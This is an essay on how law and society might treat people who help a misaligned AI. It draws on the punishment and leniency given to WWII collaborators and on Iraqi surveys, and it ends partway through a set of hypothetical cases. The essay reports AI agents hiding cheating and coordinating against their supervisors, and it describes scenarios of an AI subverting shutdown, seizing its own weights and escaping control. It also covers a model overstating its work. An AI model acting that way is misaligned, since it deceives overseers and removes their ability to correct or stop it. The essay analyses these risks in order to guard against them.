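Promising leniency to collaborators who switch sides also makes it safer to collaborate in the first place. A man deciding in 1941 whether to take a post under the occupier could expect to draw a salary for three years, then earn leniency with a few favours to the Resistance once the Allies had landed. A promise that leads officials to quit near the end of an occupation may therefore help the occupier recruit them at the start. Promising leniency to people who turn against a misaligned AI only when it begins to lose would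 create the same problem.

Elster's limit on motive is meant for people like this, but it is hard to reconcile with any public offer of leniency. Anyone who responds to the offer is acting at least partly to earn leniency, so the better the offer works, the smaller the share of genuine converts among those who accept. A government that needs defectors would do better to grant leniency in exchange for useful help, whatever the motive, and reserve the word "redemption" for people who helped without expecting anything in return.

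Courts can't see motives directly, but they can consider when someone helped and how dangerous it was. The policemen in Nancy who warned Jews in July 1942 took a serious risk when Germany still looked likely to win. Someone who first hid a resister in August 1944 was taking a small risk to protect himself from punishment after the war. The resister may still have survived because of that help, so it seems reasonable to give some credit for the harm averted and considerably more for the risk taken.

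An offer of leniency also has to reach people while they can still act on it. Norway was lenient towards passive party members who had resigned before February 1942. This rule was easy to check, and members could not easily exploit it by resigning late, but a member who had doubts in 1943 had nothing to gain under it by leaving.

### Pardon, amnesty and early release

Most collaborators who left prison early had probably never resisted anyone. They benefited from decisions governments made about whole groups. EHNE distinguishes a pardon, which a sovereign authority grants to an individual, from an amnesty, in which a people collectively forgets because it wants to reunite after an ordeal. France passed amnesty laws for collaborators in 1951 and 1953, excluding the gravest crimes. The 1953 law stated that amnesty was not rehabilitation, so its beneficiaries did not have to show they had redeemed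 themselves.

Governments had begun to soften the penalties much earlier. Huyse dates the first such measures in Belgium and the Netherlands to 1946 and 1947. Norway eased the loss of civil rights it had imposed, partly because of a growing wish for reconciliation and partly because it needed workers.

Denmark was the fastest to soften its treatment of collaborators. Its treason law of 1945 excluded them from release on probation, and the official commentary advised courts to set aside the educational purpose of punishment. That September Mogens Fog, a government minister and former resistance leader, argued in a resistance magazine that punishment was not enough. He feared that Denmark would create a "criminal pariah caste" opposed to democracy for life. His view quickly prevailed, as Lyngholm and Lundtofte describe in *From Revenge to Probation Service*. In June 1946 parliament allowed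 probation for collaborators who had served two-thirds of their sentence and at least a year, and the state opened a probation office in Copenhagen run by another former resistance member.

From 1947 the Danish justice ministry granted many pardons and sentence reductions. In 1948 it marked Constitution Day and the King's birthday by releasing many prisoners who had served half their time. Only 26 per cent of convicted collaborators served their full sentences. Prison governors complained that the ministry ignored their advice about individual prisoners. The director of prisons described a "revision neurosis", in which prisoners kept expecting a shorter sentence and so could not settle down to work or training.

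The authorities wanted a stable society and thought regular work would produce one. Lyngholm and Lundtofte insist that none of this had to do with forgiveness. Prisoners received some compulsory schooling, but the authorities did not try to talk convinced Nazis out of their beliefs. A former Waffen-SS volunteer whom the historians call Aage went home to Viborg, where his probation officer repeatedly noted that he still held Nazi views. The authorities left him alone because he did not promote those views openly.

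### What became of the Danes

Lyngholm and Lundtofte followed about a hundred convicted collaborators through prison and probation records. Sixty-seven had worked for Hipo, the auxiliary police, and most of the others were what the historians call "small" collaborators, such as volunteers for the German forces. Nearly all had moved somewhere new by the end of their two years of supervision.

The Hipo group did surprisingly well. At the end of probation, 50 of the 67 had good prospects in work, housing and family life, and resettlement had failed completely in only four cases. Among the small collaborators, about a third found stable work fairly smoothly. The rest mostly went through short, badly paid jobs, some of them in the brown-coal camps of West Jutland, and spells of unemployment. About a quarter of all those released needed help with clothing. The two groups' results were measured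 slightly differently, but the contrast is large.

The order of the trials again favoured people who had done worse things, and Hipo men returned to civilian life more easily than small collaborators. The small collaborators had simple cases, so the courts tried them first, under the harshest rules, and they came out in 1946 and 1947, when people were still angry. Hipo men typically came out from the late 1940s, when there was more work and less hostility. They had also spent longer in a prison system that now offered training, so it is impossible to tell from the records how much the training helped and how much the later release did.

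Many released prisoners coped by keeping quiet about their past. One young Hipo man, "Jens", changed his surname and never told his colleagues where he had been. "Erik", aged 21, went back to his family in Viborg, where everyone knew about his past. It took him six months to find a job, and he lost it after eight days because the other workers told the employer to choose between him and them. "Margrethe", a former informer, was working in a Copenhagen shop ten years after her contact with the Germans when an anonymous caller told her employer about it.

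### Mines in Belgium, open camps in the Netherlands

Belgian and Dutch officials also worried about creating outcasts, but they explained collaboration differently. In the Netherlands, the founders of a private supervision body, the Stichting Toezicht Politieke Delinquenten, thought most collaborators were victims of the unemployment and crisis of the 1930s. One founder, Ferdinand Hollander, was a Jewish lawyer who had spent the occupation in hiding. He helped draft a decree that let prosecutors release minor offenders, with or without conditions, instead of sending them to court.

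*De opsluiting van collaborateurs als proeftuin voor penitentiaire vernieuwing* (Grevers, 2011) describes a scheme that Belgium began in 1946 to put collaborators to work in coal mines. Each day worked took a day off a prisoner's sentence, which could nearly halve the time he had left. Volunteers earned the same wage as free miners and could support their families. In return, they signed a statement admitting their error and promising to make amends. In March 1948, the justice minister extended the sentence reduction to all political prisoners who had shown that they wanted to atone through work.

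This scheme offered redemption on agreed terms, and it had the weakness that Elster identified. A prisoner who could shorten his sentence by admitting his error had a strong reason to admit it, whatever he thought. The scheme was still fairer than a test of sincerity, because officials could count days underground more reliably than they could judge remorse.

The Dutch programmes were less uniform. From the summer of 1948 the supervision body tried open camps, where prisoners stayed during the week and went home at weekends, and it sent a selected group to work camps in the colony of New Guinea. Larger work projects came late and disappointed their organisers. In both countries, officials excluded the people they considered most dangerous from the special programmes.

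The sociologists Luc Huyse and Steven Dhondt argue that Belgium sent collaborators to the mines mainly because it wanted coal, and that re-education failed. Grevers thinks this reduces too much to economics. Collaborators also received newspapers and more family visits, and the camp at Winterslag bought oilcloth for the visitors' tables and laid out flower beds. These comforts suggest that officials wanted more than labour, but they are weak evidence about why the government chose mining.

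Grevers points out that the head of the Belgian service admitted only that vocational training had failed, mostly for lack of money and equipment. She doubts that re-education is a realistic aim at all. Most collaborators in both countries were free by the end of the 1940s, but her evidence is about what officials intended, so it can't show how their former prisoners fared.

### Whom would people in Mosul take back?

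Researchers have run experiments in Iraq on public attitudes to collaborators, which nobody did in the 1940s. The Islamic State, an armed Sunni Islamist group, governed more than five million Iraqis between 2014 and 2017. It generally removed the heads of local services and kept their staff. After the group's defeat, Iraq tried suspects under a law that, like Norway's, made membership itself a crime. Judges often decided a case in less than ten minutes, and they convicted about 98 per cent of defendants.

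In March and April 2018, interviewers surveyed a random sample of 1,458 Sunni Arab adults in Mosul, the group's former capital in Iraq. Sunni Arabs by then made up about 97 per cent of the city. The survey included two experiments.

The first, Kao and Revkin's *Retribution or Reconciliation?* (2023), described imaginary collaborators whose role, age, sex and other traits varied at random. Respondents chose a punishment for each from a five-point scale. The collaborator's role affected the choice far more than personal traits did. Respondents gave people who had paid taxes to the Islamic State punishments nearly three points milder than those they gave fighters, about the difference between the death penalty and six months of community service. Whether the act seemed voluntary also affected the punishment, more than whether the respondent had suffered violence. Kao and Revkin calculate that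 respondents treated a willing taxpayer about as harshly as someone who had unwillingly cooked for fighters or married one.

This ranking is finer than Iraqi law allowed, but the public may have misjudged who had a choice. Revkin and Kao's *Is Iraq's post-Islamic State justice strategy misguided?* (The Monkey Cage, 2019) reports that 92 per cent of respondents thought paying taxes was involuntary and 97 per cent thought fighting was voluntary. About 71 per cent also thought a municipal janitor had worked for Islamic State voluntarily, but one municipal employee told the researchers that resigning would have counted as rebellion and endangered his family.

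Mosul's residents were relatively lenient towards civilians on the group's margins, but not in general. Whitt's *Due Process and Accountability Under Transitional Justice* found in another survey experiment there that residents favoured the death penalty for involvement with the group, although they also cared about fair procedure.

### Does punishment make neighbours readier to accept someone?

The second Mosul experiment tested a common justification for long sentences, that prison lets offenders make amends and return to society. In *No Peace Without Punishment?*, Revkin and Kao (2023) asked each respondent about a cook for fighters, a fighter's wife and a municipal janitor. They randomly assigned each character no punishment, six months of community service, three years in prison or fifteen years in prison. Respondents then answered yes or no to having that person as a neighbour, which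 produced 4,374 judgements.

About 70 per cent of the answers were no. The table gives the estimated change in the share of people saying yes.

| Change in the description | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|
| Community service instead of no punishment | +4 percentage points |
| Three years in prison instead of no punishment | +4 points, but not robust |
| Fifteen years in prison instead of no punishment | No detectable effect |
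| Fighter's wife instead of cook | +11 points |
| Janitor instead of cook | +43 points |

What someone had done therefore mattered about ten times as much as any punishment they had served. Respondents who thought an act was voluntary were 13 points less likely to accept the person. Women were 6 points less accepting than men, and people who had stayed in Mosul throughout were 4 points less accepting than those who had fled. These last three figures are correlations, because the researchers could not assign beliefs or life histories at random.

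One objection is that respondents may have taken a long sentence as a sign of greater guilt. If so, fifteen years in prison might help an offender atone while also making him look more dangerous, and the two effects could cancel out. Revkin and Kao reply that Iraqis regard sentencing as too corrupt and arbitrary to reveal much about guilt. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Even if the objection is right, the finding counts against long sentences as a way of winning acceptance, because real neighbours would also see the sentence and might draw the same conclusion.

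Respondents who had refused to accept the offender were then asked what might change their minds. About 8 per cent said they would reconsider if a tribal leader asked them to, a similar share if a religious leader did, and about 10 per cent if the offender completed a rehabilitation programme. Around 15 per cent were persuaded by at least one of these. If those answers were reliable, total acceptance would rise from about 30 to about 40 per cent, a far larger increase than any sentence produced. But there was no comparison group, and people who are asked to reconsider can say yes just to be polite.

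### Signs of rehabilitation

*The irredeemability of the past* (2026), a larger study published in *Political Psychology*, gives good reason to distrust those polite answers. It reports an experiment with 4,592 Iraqis whose communities faced the return or resettlement of displaced people accused of collaborating with the Islamic State. The respondents came from Baghdad, Anbar and Ninewa and included Sunnis and Shias, according to the project's report to its funder, *From Revenge to Forgiveness* (Kao 2019). The experiment varied the descriptions of what the accused had done as a collaborator and how he had behaved since.

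Past conduct again strongly predicted whether people wanted reconciliation or revenge, while signs of rehabilitation and the sponsorship of trusted authorities had little or no effect. Because this study varied such signals at random, it is better evidence than the follow-up questions in Mosul. It suggests that a tribal leader's endorsement influences people less than they say it does when asked directly. The researchers argue that people morally condemn a past crime and also use it to judge quickly whether the person would be a useful or a risky associate. A certificate from a rehabilitation course apparently does little to change either judgement.

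The one exception was that people responded more favourably to accused collaborators who had helped security efforts against the Islamic State. This is the closest thing in the study to the resistance record that French and Norwegian defendants offered, so the Iraqi public did not reject redemption altogether. Helping to fight a former ally is dangerous and hard to fake, which may be why it impressed people more than a course did. They may also have valued the help itself.

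Courts may lose public trust if they show mercy that people think is undeserved. In a related experiment with 4,594 Iraqis, Kao (2026), in *The Injustice Gap*, varied the punishment and the authority that imposed it. When the punishment differed from what a respondent thought proportionate, the authority's perceived legitimacy fell by nearly three-quarters of a standard deviation, a large effect. Excessive punishment and excessive leniency both reduced legitimacy. So a government that wants the public to keep respecting its courts has reason to release the janitor early and to be very careful about forgiving someone like Bousquet.

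### Opinion in Ukraine

Ukrainians have had to form their opinions while the war continues. Censor.NET's *46% of Ukrainians support criminal liability for any cooperation with occupation administrations* reports a survey by the polling group Rating. In it, 46 per cent wanted to punish any cooperation with the occupier, down 6 points since 2023, and 52 per cent wanted to punish only cooperation that had led to serious consequences.

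Ukraine's collaboration statute is closer to the stricter view. But "any cooperation" is abstract, and people who endorse it may not be thinking of an electrician who restored his neighbours' power. In Mosul, respondents drew sharp distinctions when asked about particular roles. A Ukrainian survey that asked separately about the electrician, the school director and the police volunteer would show much better what people want.

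In the same poll, 40 per cent thought an amnesty possible in return for useful work on rebuilding the country, and for crimes that had caused no deaths. Exchanging work for amnesty resembles the Belgian idea of working off a sentence, and the community service that did slightly better than prison in Mosul. More Ukrainians might accept it once the fighting has stopped, as western Europeans came to accept milder treatment.

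### Stated attitudes and real neighbours

French and Norwegian courts sometimes gave great weight to later resistance, while Iraqi respondents mostly ignored signs of reform. This is weak evidence that courts forgive more readily than the public, because the courts and the respondents belonged to different countries and judged different conduct, and many of the signs of reform in Iraq were much weaker than a resistance record. It better supports the conclusion that a collaborator who has completed a programme or served a long sentence should not expect his neighbours to forget what he did.

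The experiments also measured what people said about a fictional person. Accepting or refusing an imaginary cook has no consequences, so people might treat a real person more harshly or more kindly than their answers suggest. The Danish workers who had Erik dismissed acted on their hostility, and they did not need to think that a court had been too lenient to do so.

After the liberation of the Netherlands, the authorities arrested more than 100,000 suspected collaborators. In *‘Enkel en alleen in dit geval’*, Grevers studied letters that relatives, friends and neighbours wrote to the police and courts in defence of the accused. The title means "only and exclusively in this case", which suggests that the letter writers wanted an exception more than a general amnesty. Many of them may have agreed that collaborators deserved prison but still wanted the person they knew to be released.

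## Where an AI differs from an occupier

The Dutch neighbours who wrote to the courts after the liberation might disagree about what the accused deserved, but they all knew who had occupied their country and that the occupation was over. People judging those who helped an AI might not know who the occupier was or whether the occupation had ended. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel told parliament that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Although that sounds like an occupation, such a power would differ from the German army in ways that change how much blame its helpers deserve, or how confidently anyone could assign it.

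### Hidden and disputed aims

Someone who works for an AI may know that his client is an AI without knowing what it is trying to achieve, whereas a Norwegian who joined the German security police knew that Germany wanted to win the war. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the break-in at Hugging Face involved more than a thousand OpenAI agents, which tried to hide their cheating and coordination and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. OpenAI had much better access to these agents than any freelancer would have and still did not stop them in time, which suggests that an outsider might see very little.

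Even people with good access to an AI system may disagree about what its behavior means. Someone could have told Bruno Tesch what the camps were doing with his gas. But an engineer who sees an AI system behave oddly may hear one expert call it a training fault and another call it evidence of a hidden goal. If he keeps the system running and it later harms people, the warning will look much clearer than it did at the time.

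This difference lowers the guilt of most helpers and makes many of the others harder to judge. But a technician who knows that an AI is breaking into other companies' computers knows enough to stop helping, even if nobody can tell him why it is doing so. Expert disagreement is also a poor excuse for switching off a safeguard, because safeguards exist for cases where nobody is sure.

### What loyalty a helper breaks

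Treason depends on a relationship between the traitor and the country he betrays. In *Punishing Disloyalty?*, the legal scholar Youngjae Lee (2012) illustrates this with an American and a Russian who each pass American military secrets to a foreign government. Most people would call only the American a traitor. Lee explains that American treason law also applies only to the American, because it covers only people who owe allegiance to the United States, while the espionage laws cover both men. If an engineer in California and a courier in Warsaw help the same AI, it is unclear whether either has betrayed a country, or which one.

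The philosopher Cécile Fabre argues in *The morality of treason* (2020) that a person must be a genuine member of a society to betray it, whatever their nationality. Genuine members belong to the society in good faith, and it does not routinely violate their basic rights. William Joyce, who broadcast for Germany, turned out at his trial to be an American citizen, but the British courts convicted him because he had held a British passport and enjoyed the Crown's protection. Fabre also thinks he was a traitor, but because he was a genuine member of British society. She doubts that a black American living under segregation in Mississippi in the 1950s would have been a traitor for passing secrets to Moscow, because he did not have that kind of membership.

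Fabre gives three reasons why treason by people who do belong is wrong unless they can justify it. A traitor may betray his fellow citizens' trust, break a commitment such as an official's promise of secrecy, or undermine institutions that he benefits from and that others depend on.

The first two reasons apply fairly well to an engineer at an AI company who helps a system escape. The company is not a political community, but his colleagues trusted him, and he probably signed an agreement. The third applies to any citizen who helps an AI that threatens the government protecting him. None of the three reasons clearly applies to the courier in Warsaw if the AI is attacking only American institutions.

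Geoffrey Miller's phrase "betrayers of our species" suggests that everyone owes loyalty to humanity. Fabre's account gives this idea little support, because humanity has no government or common institutions to which people have pledged themselves. She does think that everyone has a duty not to expose other people to serious wrongful harm, whatever their relationship to them. But this is not a duty of loyalty, since even an outsider can break it.

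Treason charges have not fitted even some people who joined an armed enemy. In *Why British jihadists can't be charged with treason*, Fabre (2019) argued that the charge was unavailable against the estimated 800 Britons who had joined the Islamic State. An AI with no territory or soldiers would be an even less conventional enemy.

### When betrayal is justified

Fabre also defends some traitors, arguing that passing secrets to a foreign power can be permissible, and sometimes a duty, as a way of stopping serious violations of people's rights. Her main example is Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for British intelligence and had good evidence that Britain would use his information justly. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who worked for Moscow, had no such evidence about the Soviet Union.

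Someone who helps an AI might make a similar claim. An employee who discovers that his company is using an AI system to spy on dissidents might help the system escape, believing he is stopping the abuse. Under Fabre's test, he would need good grounds for believing that his help would protect people more than it endangered them. He can hardly have such grounds if he doesn't know what the AI will do once it is free. Giving the evidence to a court or a newspaper would be much easier to justify.

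The secrecy of an AI's aims protects a courier who had no reason to suspect anything, but it weakens the defence of an employee who knowingly releases a system because he hopes its aims are good.

### Harm as a basis that needs no allegiance

Lee doubts that disloyalty to a country is blameworthy, because people do not choose where they are born. He also rejects the common comparison with disloyalty to one's family, because most citizens never meet one another. He thinks traitors and spies are instead guilty of usurpation, by which he means making decisions about defence and foreign relations that belong to the state.

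This idea carries over to AI better than loyalty does. An engineer who releases a powerful system decides for everyone it might affect, and nobody gave him the authority to do that. Fabre objects that Lee's argument would also condemn the French citizens who fought with the Allies against Vichy. She is right that usurpation can't always be wrong, but it can still be a reason to blame someone who has no comparable justification.

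Harm is a simpler basis for judgment. Westeren, in *Against Treason*, points out that sabotage and killing are crimes whether or not they help the King's enemies, and doubts that killing a soldier is more blameworthy than killing a passer-by. On this view, a court could judge both the engineer and the courier by how much harm each helped to cause and what each knew. The Norwegian courts, using this standard, could not have treated the arrests that Knut Rød organised as a side issue.

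A standard based on harm is weak because one helper among thousands may make no measurable difference, and the authorities may stop an AI before it hurts anyone. The law would have to count serious risk as well as actual harm, as it does with drunk drivers who get home safely. Breach of trust could then make the offence more serious. Fabre thinks a traitor commits a worse wrong than an outsider who causes the same harm, and worse still if he is an official. That seems right for an engineer whose job was to contain the system. So the lack of a clear allegiance makes "traitor" a poor word for most helpers, but does little to reduce their guilt.

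### When ordinary use becomes collaboration

Danish law exempted normal trade with the Germans. Dealing with an AI system is even more innocent, because customers normally start when the system is lawful and nobody has reason to think it hostile. They may also find it hard to stop if their employer or hospital depends on it. Proof that someone used or paid for a system that turned out to be misaligned would therefore show almost nothing about their guilt.

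One way to draw the line is to choose an event after which continuing to help is wrong. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, defines one possible event. In a "loss-of-control scenario", a large AI system, outside structured testing, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include the system subverting a shutdown mechanism and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

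That definition is reasonable for deciding when the government may order a company to restrict or shut down a system, which is the bill's purpose. It would be far too broad as a starting point for punishing users. A model that overstates its work to please its customers might already be pursuing a goal its developer never intended, and the customers would not know.

A better line between users and collaborators would depend on what the helper knew and whether he went beyond ordinary use. Suppose the government orders everyone to stop using a certain system. An accountant who misses the news and keeps using it for a week is still an ordinary user. A technician who reads the order and moves a copy of the system to a server abroad, where the government can't enforce the order, is a collaborator. Many cases will fall between these two, so this difference between an AI and an occupier mostly makes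 guilt harder to judge.

### Power that passes gradually

Norwegian courts could judge people's conduct from the date of the German invasion, but a loss of control to AI might have no such date. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could gradually lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. If AI can do most work better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human decisions will lose business to one that doesn't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that gain from the change can use their money to influence politics and culture, which makes the change harder for voters to reverse.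 People might remain prosperous for years while their influence shrank, and in the worst case they would be unable to afford food or energy.

Voters and governments might well stop this process, although Kulveit and colleagues doubt that anyone yet has a concrete and plausible plan to do so. If they don't stop it, it will be very hard to say who collaborated. A manager who replaces her staff with AI contributes a little to the outcome, but she breaks no law and no hostile power has asked for her help. If she refused, a competitor would probably take her customers.

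Gradual change therefore lowers the guilt of nearly everyone involved, and criminal trials would be the wrong response to it. Jaspers's idea of political guilt fits better because it does not require anyone to have committed a crime. A few people might still deserve punishment for particular acts. An official who secretly removed the last means of switching off a system, after experts had warned him not to, would be guilty from the day he did it, so a court would not need to decide when humanity had lost control.

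### What a helper would expect to gain

Courts could try collaborators only because Germany lost. If a misaligned AI won, there might be no human courts left to try its helpers. That does not make the helpers less guilty, but it weakens the threat of punishment, because they will face trial only if the AI fails.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. The numbers here are invented. Let p be the helper's own estimate of the chance that the AI prevails, and let G be what he would gain from having helped if it does. Let q be the chance that a court convicts him if the AI fails, and let S be how bad the penalty would be for him, measured in the same units as G. Looking only at his own interests, he has reason to help when

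pG > (1 − p)qS.

Rearranging gives a threshold for p:

p > qS / (G + qS).

If G is 10, S is 40 and q is 0.5, then qS is 20 and the threshold is 20/30, or about 0.67. He would help only if he thought the AI was at least twice as likely to win as to lose. If q falls to 0.1, qS is 4 and the threshold falls to 4/14, or about 0.29. He might then help an AI he expected to fail.

| Gain and penalty | Threshold if q = 0.5 | Threshold if q = 0.1 |
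|---|---|---|
| G = 10, S = 40 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| G = 10, S = 80 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| G = 1, S = 40 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

In this model, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of conviction. Expecting early release makes helping more attractive. If the helper thinks he will serve only half his sentence, as many Danish collaborators did, S falls from 40 to 20 and the first threshold drops from 0.67 to 0.5. Payment in advance also makes helping more attractive, because he keeps it whoever wins. An advance worth 2 would lower the 0.29 threshold to about 0.14.

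The threat of punishment is weakest when the AI looks likely to win. To deter someone who puts p at 0.9, the expected penalty qS would have to be at least nine times as large as G. At 0.99 it would have to be 99 times as large, and no prison sentence could grow that much. A law against helping would therefore work best early on, while most people still expected the AI to fail. Kalyvas similarly found that people collaborate with whoever seems likely to stay in control.

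G might also be much smaller than the helper hopes. Suppose he would gain 10 if the AI kept its promise and lose 5 if it did not, perhaps because it would get rid of anyone who knew how it had gained power. If he puts the chance that it keeps the promise at 40 per cent, G is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5, which is 1. As the table shows, the threshold with weak enforcement then rises from 0.29 to 0.80. If he puts the chance below one third, G is negative and he should expect to lose by helping at any value of p. Giving people good reasons to distrust an AI's promises might therefore deter more of them than longer prison sentences would.

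Among other simplifications, the model treats p as fixed, although an engineer who releases a system may considerably raise its chance of winning. If he would suffer under its rule along with everyone else, he should weigh that added risk against what he gains by helping. A courier has almost no effect on the outcome, so she could gain from helping even if all couriers doing the same would leave everyone worse off.

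The model also doesn't describe believers or people the AI has deceived. A believer may want the AI to win even if he gets nothing from it, and may be willing to go to prison. A deceived worker has no reason to think about p, because she doesn't know that an AI is trying to gain power.

### Could siding with an AI be a rational bargain?

Some people who discuss AI risk online think helping an AI could be a sensible deal. In one argument, humanity is like a badly organised alien species that oppresses its subjects and is building AI. A subject of the aliens might do better to side with the AI, because the aliens are bad at coordinating and keeping promises, and even the well-meaning ones would probably not reward him later. An AI might be much better at remembering who had helped it.

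One reply in the same discussions is that an AI seeking to take over and one willing to live peacefully with people could look the same at first. Both would make attractive promises and keep the early ones, because people could still punish them for cheating. Their good behaviour at that stage would be weak evidence of how they would behave once nobody could punish them.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) reach a similar conclusion about large promises in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which uses game theory to model a conflict between people and AI systems with different goals. Both sides would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other, so each has reason to strike first. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue. Small, repeated exchanges are more reliable, because each side gains from continuing to trade.

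A helper's bargain looks much more like the large promise. He helps now and is to be rewarded after the AI has won, when no court can make the AI keep its promise. His position is somewhat better if the AI will still need him afterwards. A wartime mayor could bargain with the Germans because they continued to need his authority in the town, whereas a technician who has handed over the only password he knows has nothing left to bargain with.

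The reply is persuasive about distant rewards, but it doesn't apply to weekly wages, which a helper can check. A good bargain wouldn't excuse the helper either. Some of Sabiani's clients in Marseille acted rationally in their own interest when they betrayed Jews to the Germans. A person who protects himself by endangering others deserves more blame if he has thought it through, unless the threat he faced was serious enough to count as duress.

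Salib and Goldstein would go further and let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, even if the systems' goals conflict with human ones. They think ordinary trade would give both sides a reason to avoid violence. If they are right, a law against all dealings with misaligned AI would be dangerous as well as unfair, because it would forbid trade that might prevent violence. Their proposal is compatible with a law that punishes only those who knowingly help an AI commit harmful acts or escape human control.

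### What a law written in advance would have to specify

Seemann (2024), in *Occupation*, describes how, during the occupation, Norway's exile government and resistance prepared the legal basis for the postwar trials. A parliament that acted before any misaligned AI had gained power could give people fairer warning and avoid retroactive punishment. But it would have to define the offence without knowing what the AI would be like or what help it would need.

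People would need to know which systems they must not help. A possible model is the UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill*, which lets the authorities designate bodies involved in threats from foreign powers and creates offences relating to those bodies. A similar public notice about an AI system would warn potential helpers and give courts a date after which helpers could be expected to know about the danger. It would be less effective against software than against an organisation, because an AI could copy itself and hire people under another name. Ministers might also hesitate to name a profitable system while experts still disagreed about it. Courts should therefore treat a notice as one way to prove that a defendant knew about the danger, and accept other evidence too.

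The law should then list the kinds of help it forbids. These could include copying a system to evade a lawful shutdown order, hiding it from inspectors, and obtaining money or equipment for it. Expressing opinions should stay lawful, and so should work that people depend on. If a hospital's ventilators run on a system the government has just banned, the nurse who keeps them going until a replacement arrives is in much the same position as the Ukrainian electrician who restored his neighbours' power.

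The offence should cover only people who knowingly help a misaligned AI. The law should also allow duress as an excuse and promise leniency to people who stop early and report what they know.

The drafters would also have to address the fact that an accomplice normally assists a person. They could borrow wording from the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, a bill about developers of advanced AI, whose definition of "critical harm" includes conduct by an AI model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a human had committed it. If the offence were helping with such conduct, prosecutors would not have to prove that software can have a guilty mind.

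### What the bills of 2026 cover

None of the main bills on dangerous AI creates a separate offence of helping a misaligned system that is already running, although a less prominent bill might. Lieu's bill imposes civil penalties of up to $20 million a day on large companies and does not mention individual helpers. The Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking also concerns operators and developers.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, has the heaviest penalties for individuals of any American proposal. According to their summary, it would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence and punish attempts to violate or circumvent the ban with up to 20 years in prison. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any such system. Someone who hid a copy from the agency might be circumventing the ban, but the summary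 does not discuss people who help a system after it has escaped.

Sobel's bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* written by the campaign group ControlAI, comes closer. It would criminalise developing a superintelligent system, facilitating its development, deploying it or operating it. The maximum sentence would be life, and judges would have to consider the offender's role and level of control. Under the bill, an AI can count as able to do something independently even if it relies on people who merely provide "resources, access, or execution at the direction of the system". But the bill mentions these people only to assess what the AI can do, and creates no offence for them.

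A separate clause covers anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to an offence "by another person". The draft's definition of a person includes companies and partnerships, but an AI system would not qualify unless the law made it capable of legal liability. If an AI had escaped and no human was operating it, its helpers would therefore not be contributing to another person's offence. A prosecutor could argue that a technician who kept the AI's servers running was operating the system himself, since the draft does not define "operating". That argument would be much harder to make against someone who only collected parcels for the AI.

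The same clause is too harsh on people who help a company build such a system. A defendant has to show that he did not intend to contribute, could not reasonably have known that he was contributing, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A careless contractor who never realised what the company was building would fail this test and could in theory face life imprisonment. The draft's rules on leniency are better. They would reduce the liability of someone who gives the authorities useful information about another person's offence before coming under investigation, so a court would not have to decide whether he was sincere.

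The bill is unlikely to become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support it but was considering narrower national security measures. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the ban, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

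If the draft did pass unchanged, it would create strange differences in punishment. The careless contractor could face a life sentence, while a devotee who lied to inspectors to protect an AI that no human controlled might face at most two years for obstruction.

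## Grading six hypothetical helpers of an AI

Suppose an AI system escapes from the company that built it and copies itself onto computers in several countries. It tries to take control of one country by breaking into banks, power companies and hospitals, and patients die when hospital equipment fails. Six people help it. Five do so before it controls the country, and the sixth works under its rule, which people later end.

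The verdicts on these six fictional helpers apply the standards of the postwar courts, with some corrections for what those courts got wrong. They are not settled law, and someone who weighed the same history differently could reasonably disagree.

### Five questions and four responses

The postwar rankings suggest asking five questions about each person:

- What did they do, and what harm followed?
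- What did they know?
- How free were they to refuse?
- What position did they hold?
- What did they do afterwards?

Someone who knew nothing, or had no real chance to refuse, does not deserve punishment, however much harm followed. For everyone else, the verdict starts from the amount of harm. A position of authority makes it harsher, and later conduct can make it more lenient. Motive is not on the list of questions because courts found it so hard to establish, but it matters when comparing the believer with someone who helps for money.

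The possible responses are no action, exclusion from posts, forfeiture of gains, and prison. A court could combine the last three. Exclusion here means a ban on certain jobs, such as running AI systems or holding senior public office. It is narrower than Norway's loss of civil rights because the person can still vote. A "short" prison sentence means up to three years, the most that Norway's Treason Decree allowed.

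*Wrongdoers* warns that we may lose our moral convictions about a group of offenders as we learn more about individual cases. This section gives only a few facts about each of the six helpers, so their cases are easier to judge than real ones would be.

### The courier

A courier accepts a job through an app. She collects a sealed box of computer parts and takes it to a warehouse for the usual fee, and nothing about the job seems odd. The AI placed the order, and it uses the parts in its attacks on the hospitals.

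Nobody should take any action against her. She resembles the people whom Danish law exempted because they had only done ordinary wage labour. Prosecutors sometimes did not charge people who knew much more than she does. *The Zyklon B Case*, the UN War Crimes Commission's report on the trial of Bruno Tesch, records that two of his former employees, Emil Sehm and Erna Biagini, testified that they had read in a 1942 travel report that the gas could be used on human beings. Both appeared as witnesses, not defendants, as the lawyer for Tesch's deputy, Karl Weinbacher, pointed out.

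The AI may depend on errands like hers, but she could not have found out who the client was by taking reasonable care. She should keep her fee because it was the normal price for honest work.

### The technician

A stranger offers a technician ten times his usual rate to install and maintain servers in a disused factory. The stranger wants the machines left out of the building's records and the remote shutdown switch removed. The technician guesses that something illegal is going on and decides not to ask what. The AI attacks the hospitals from these servers.

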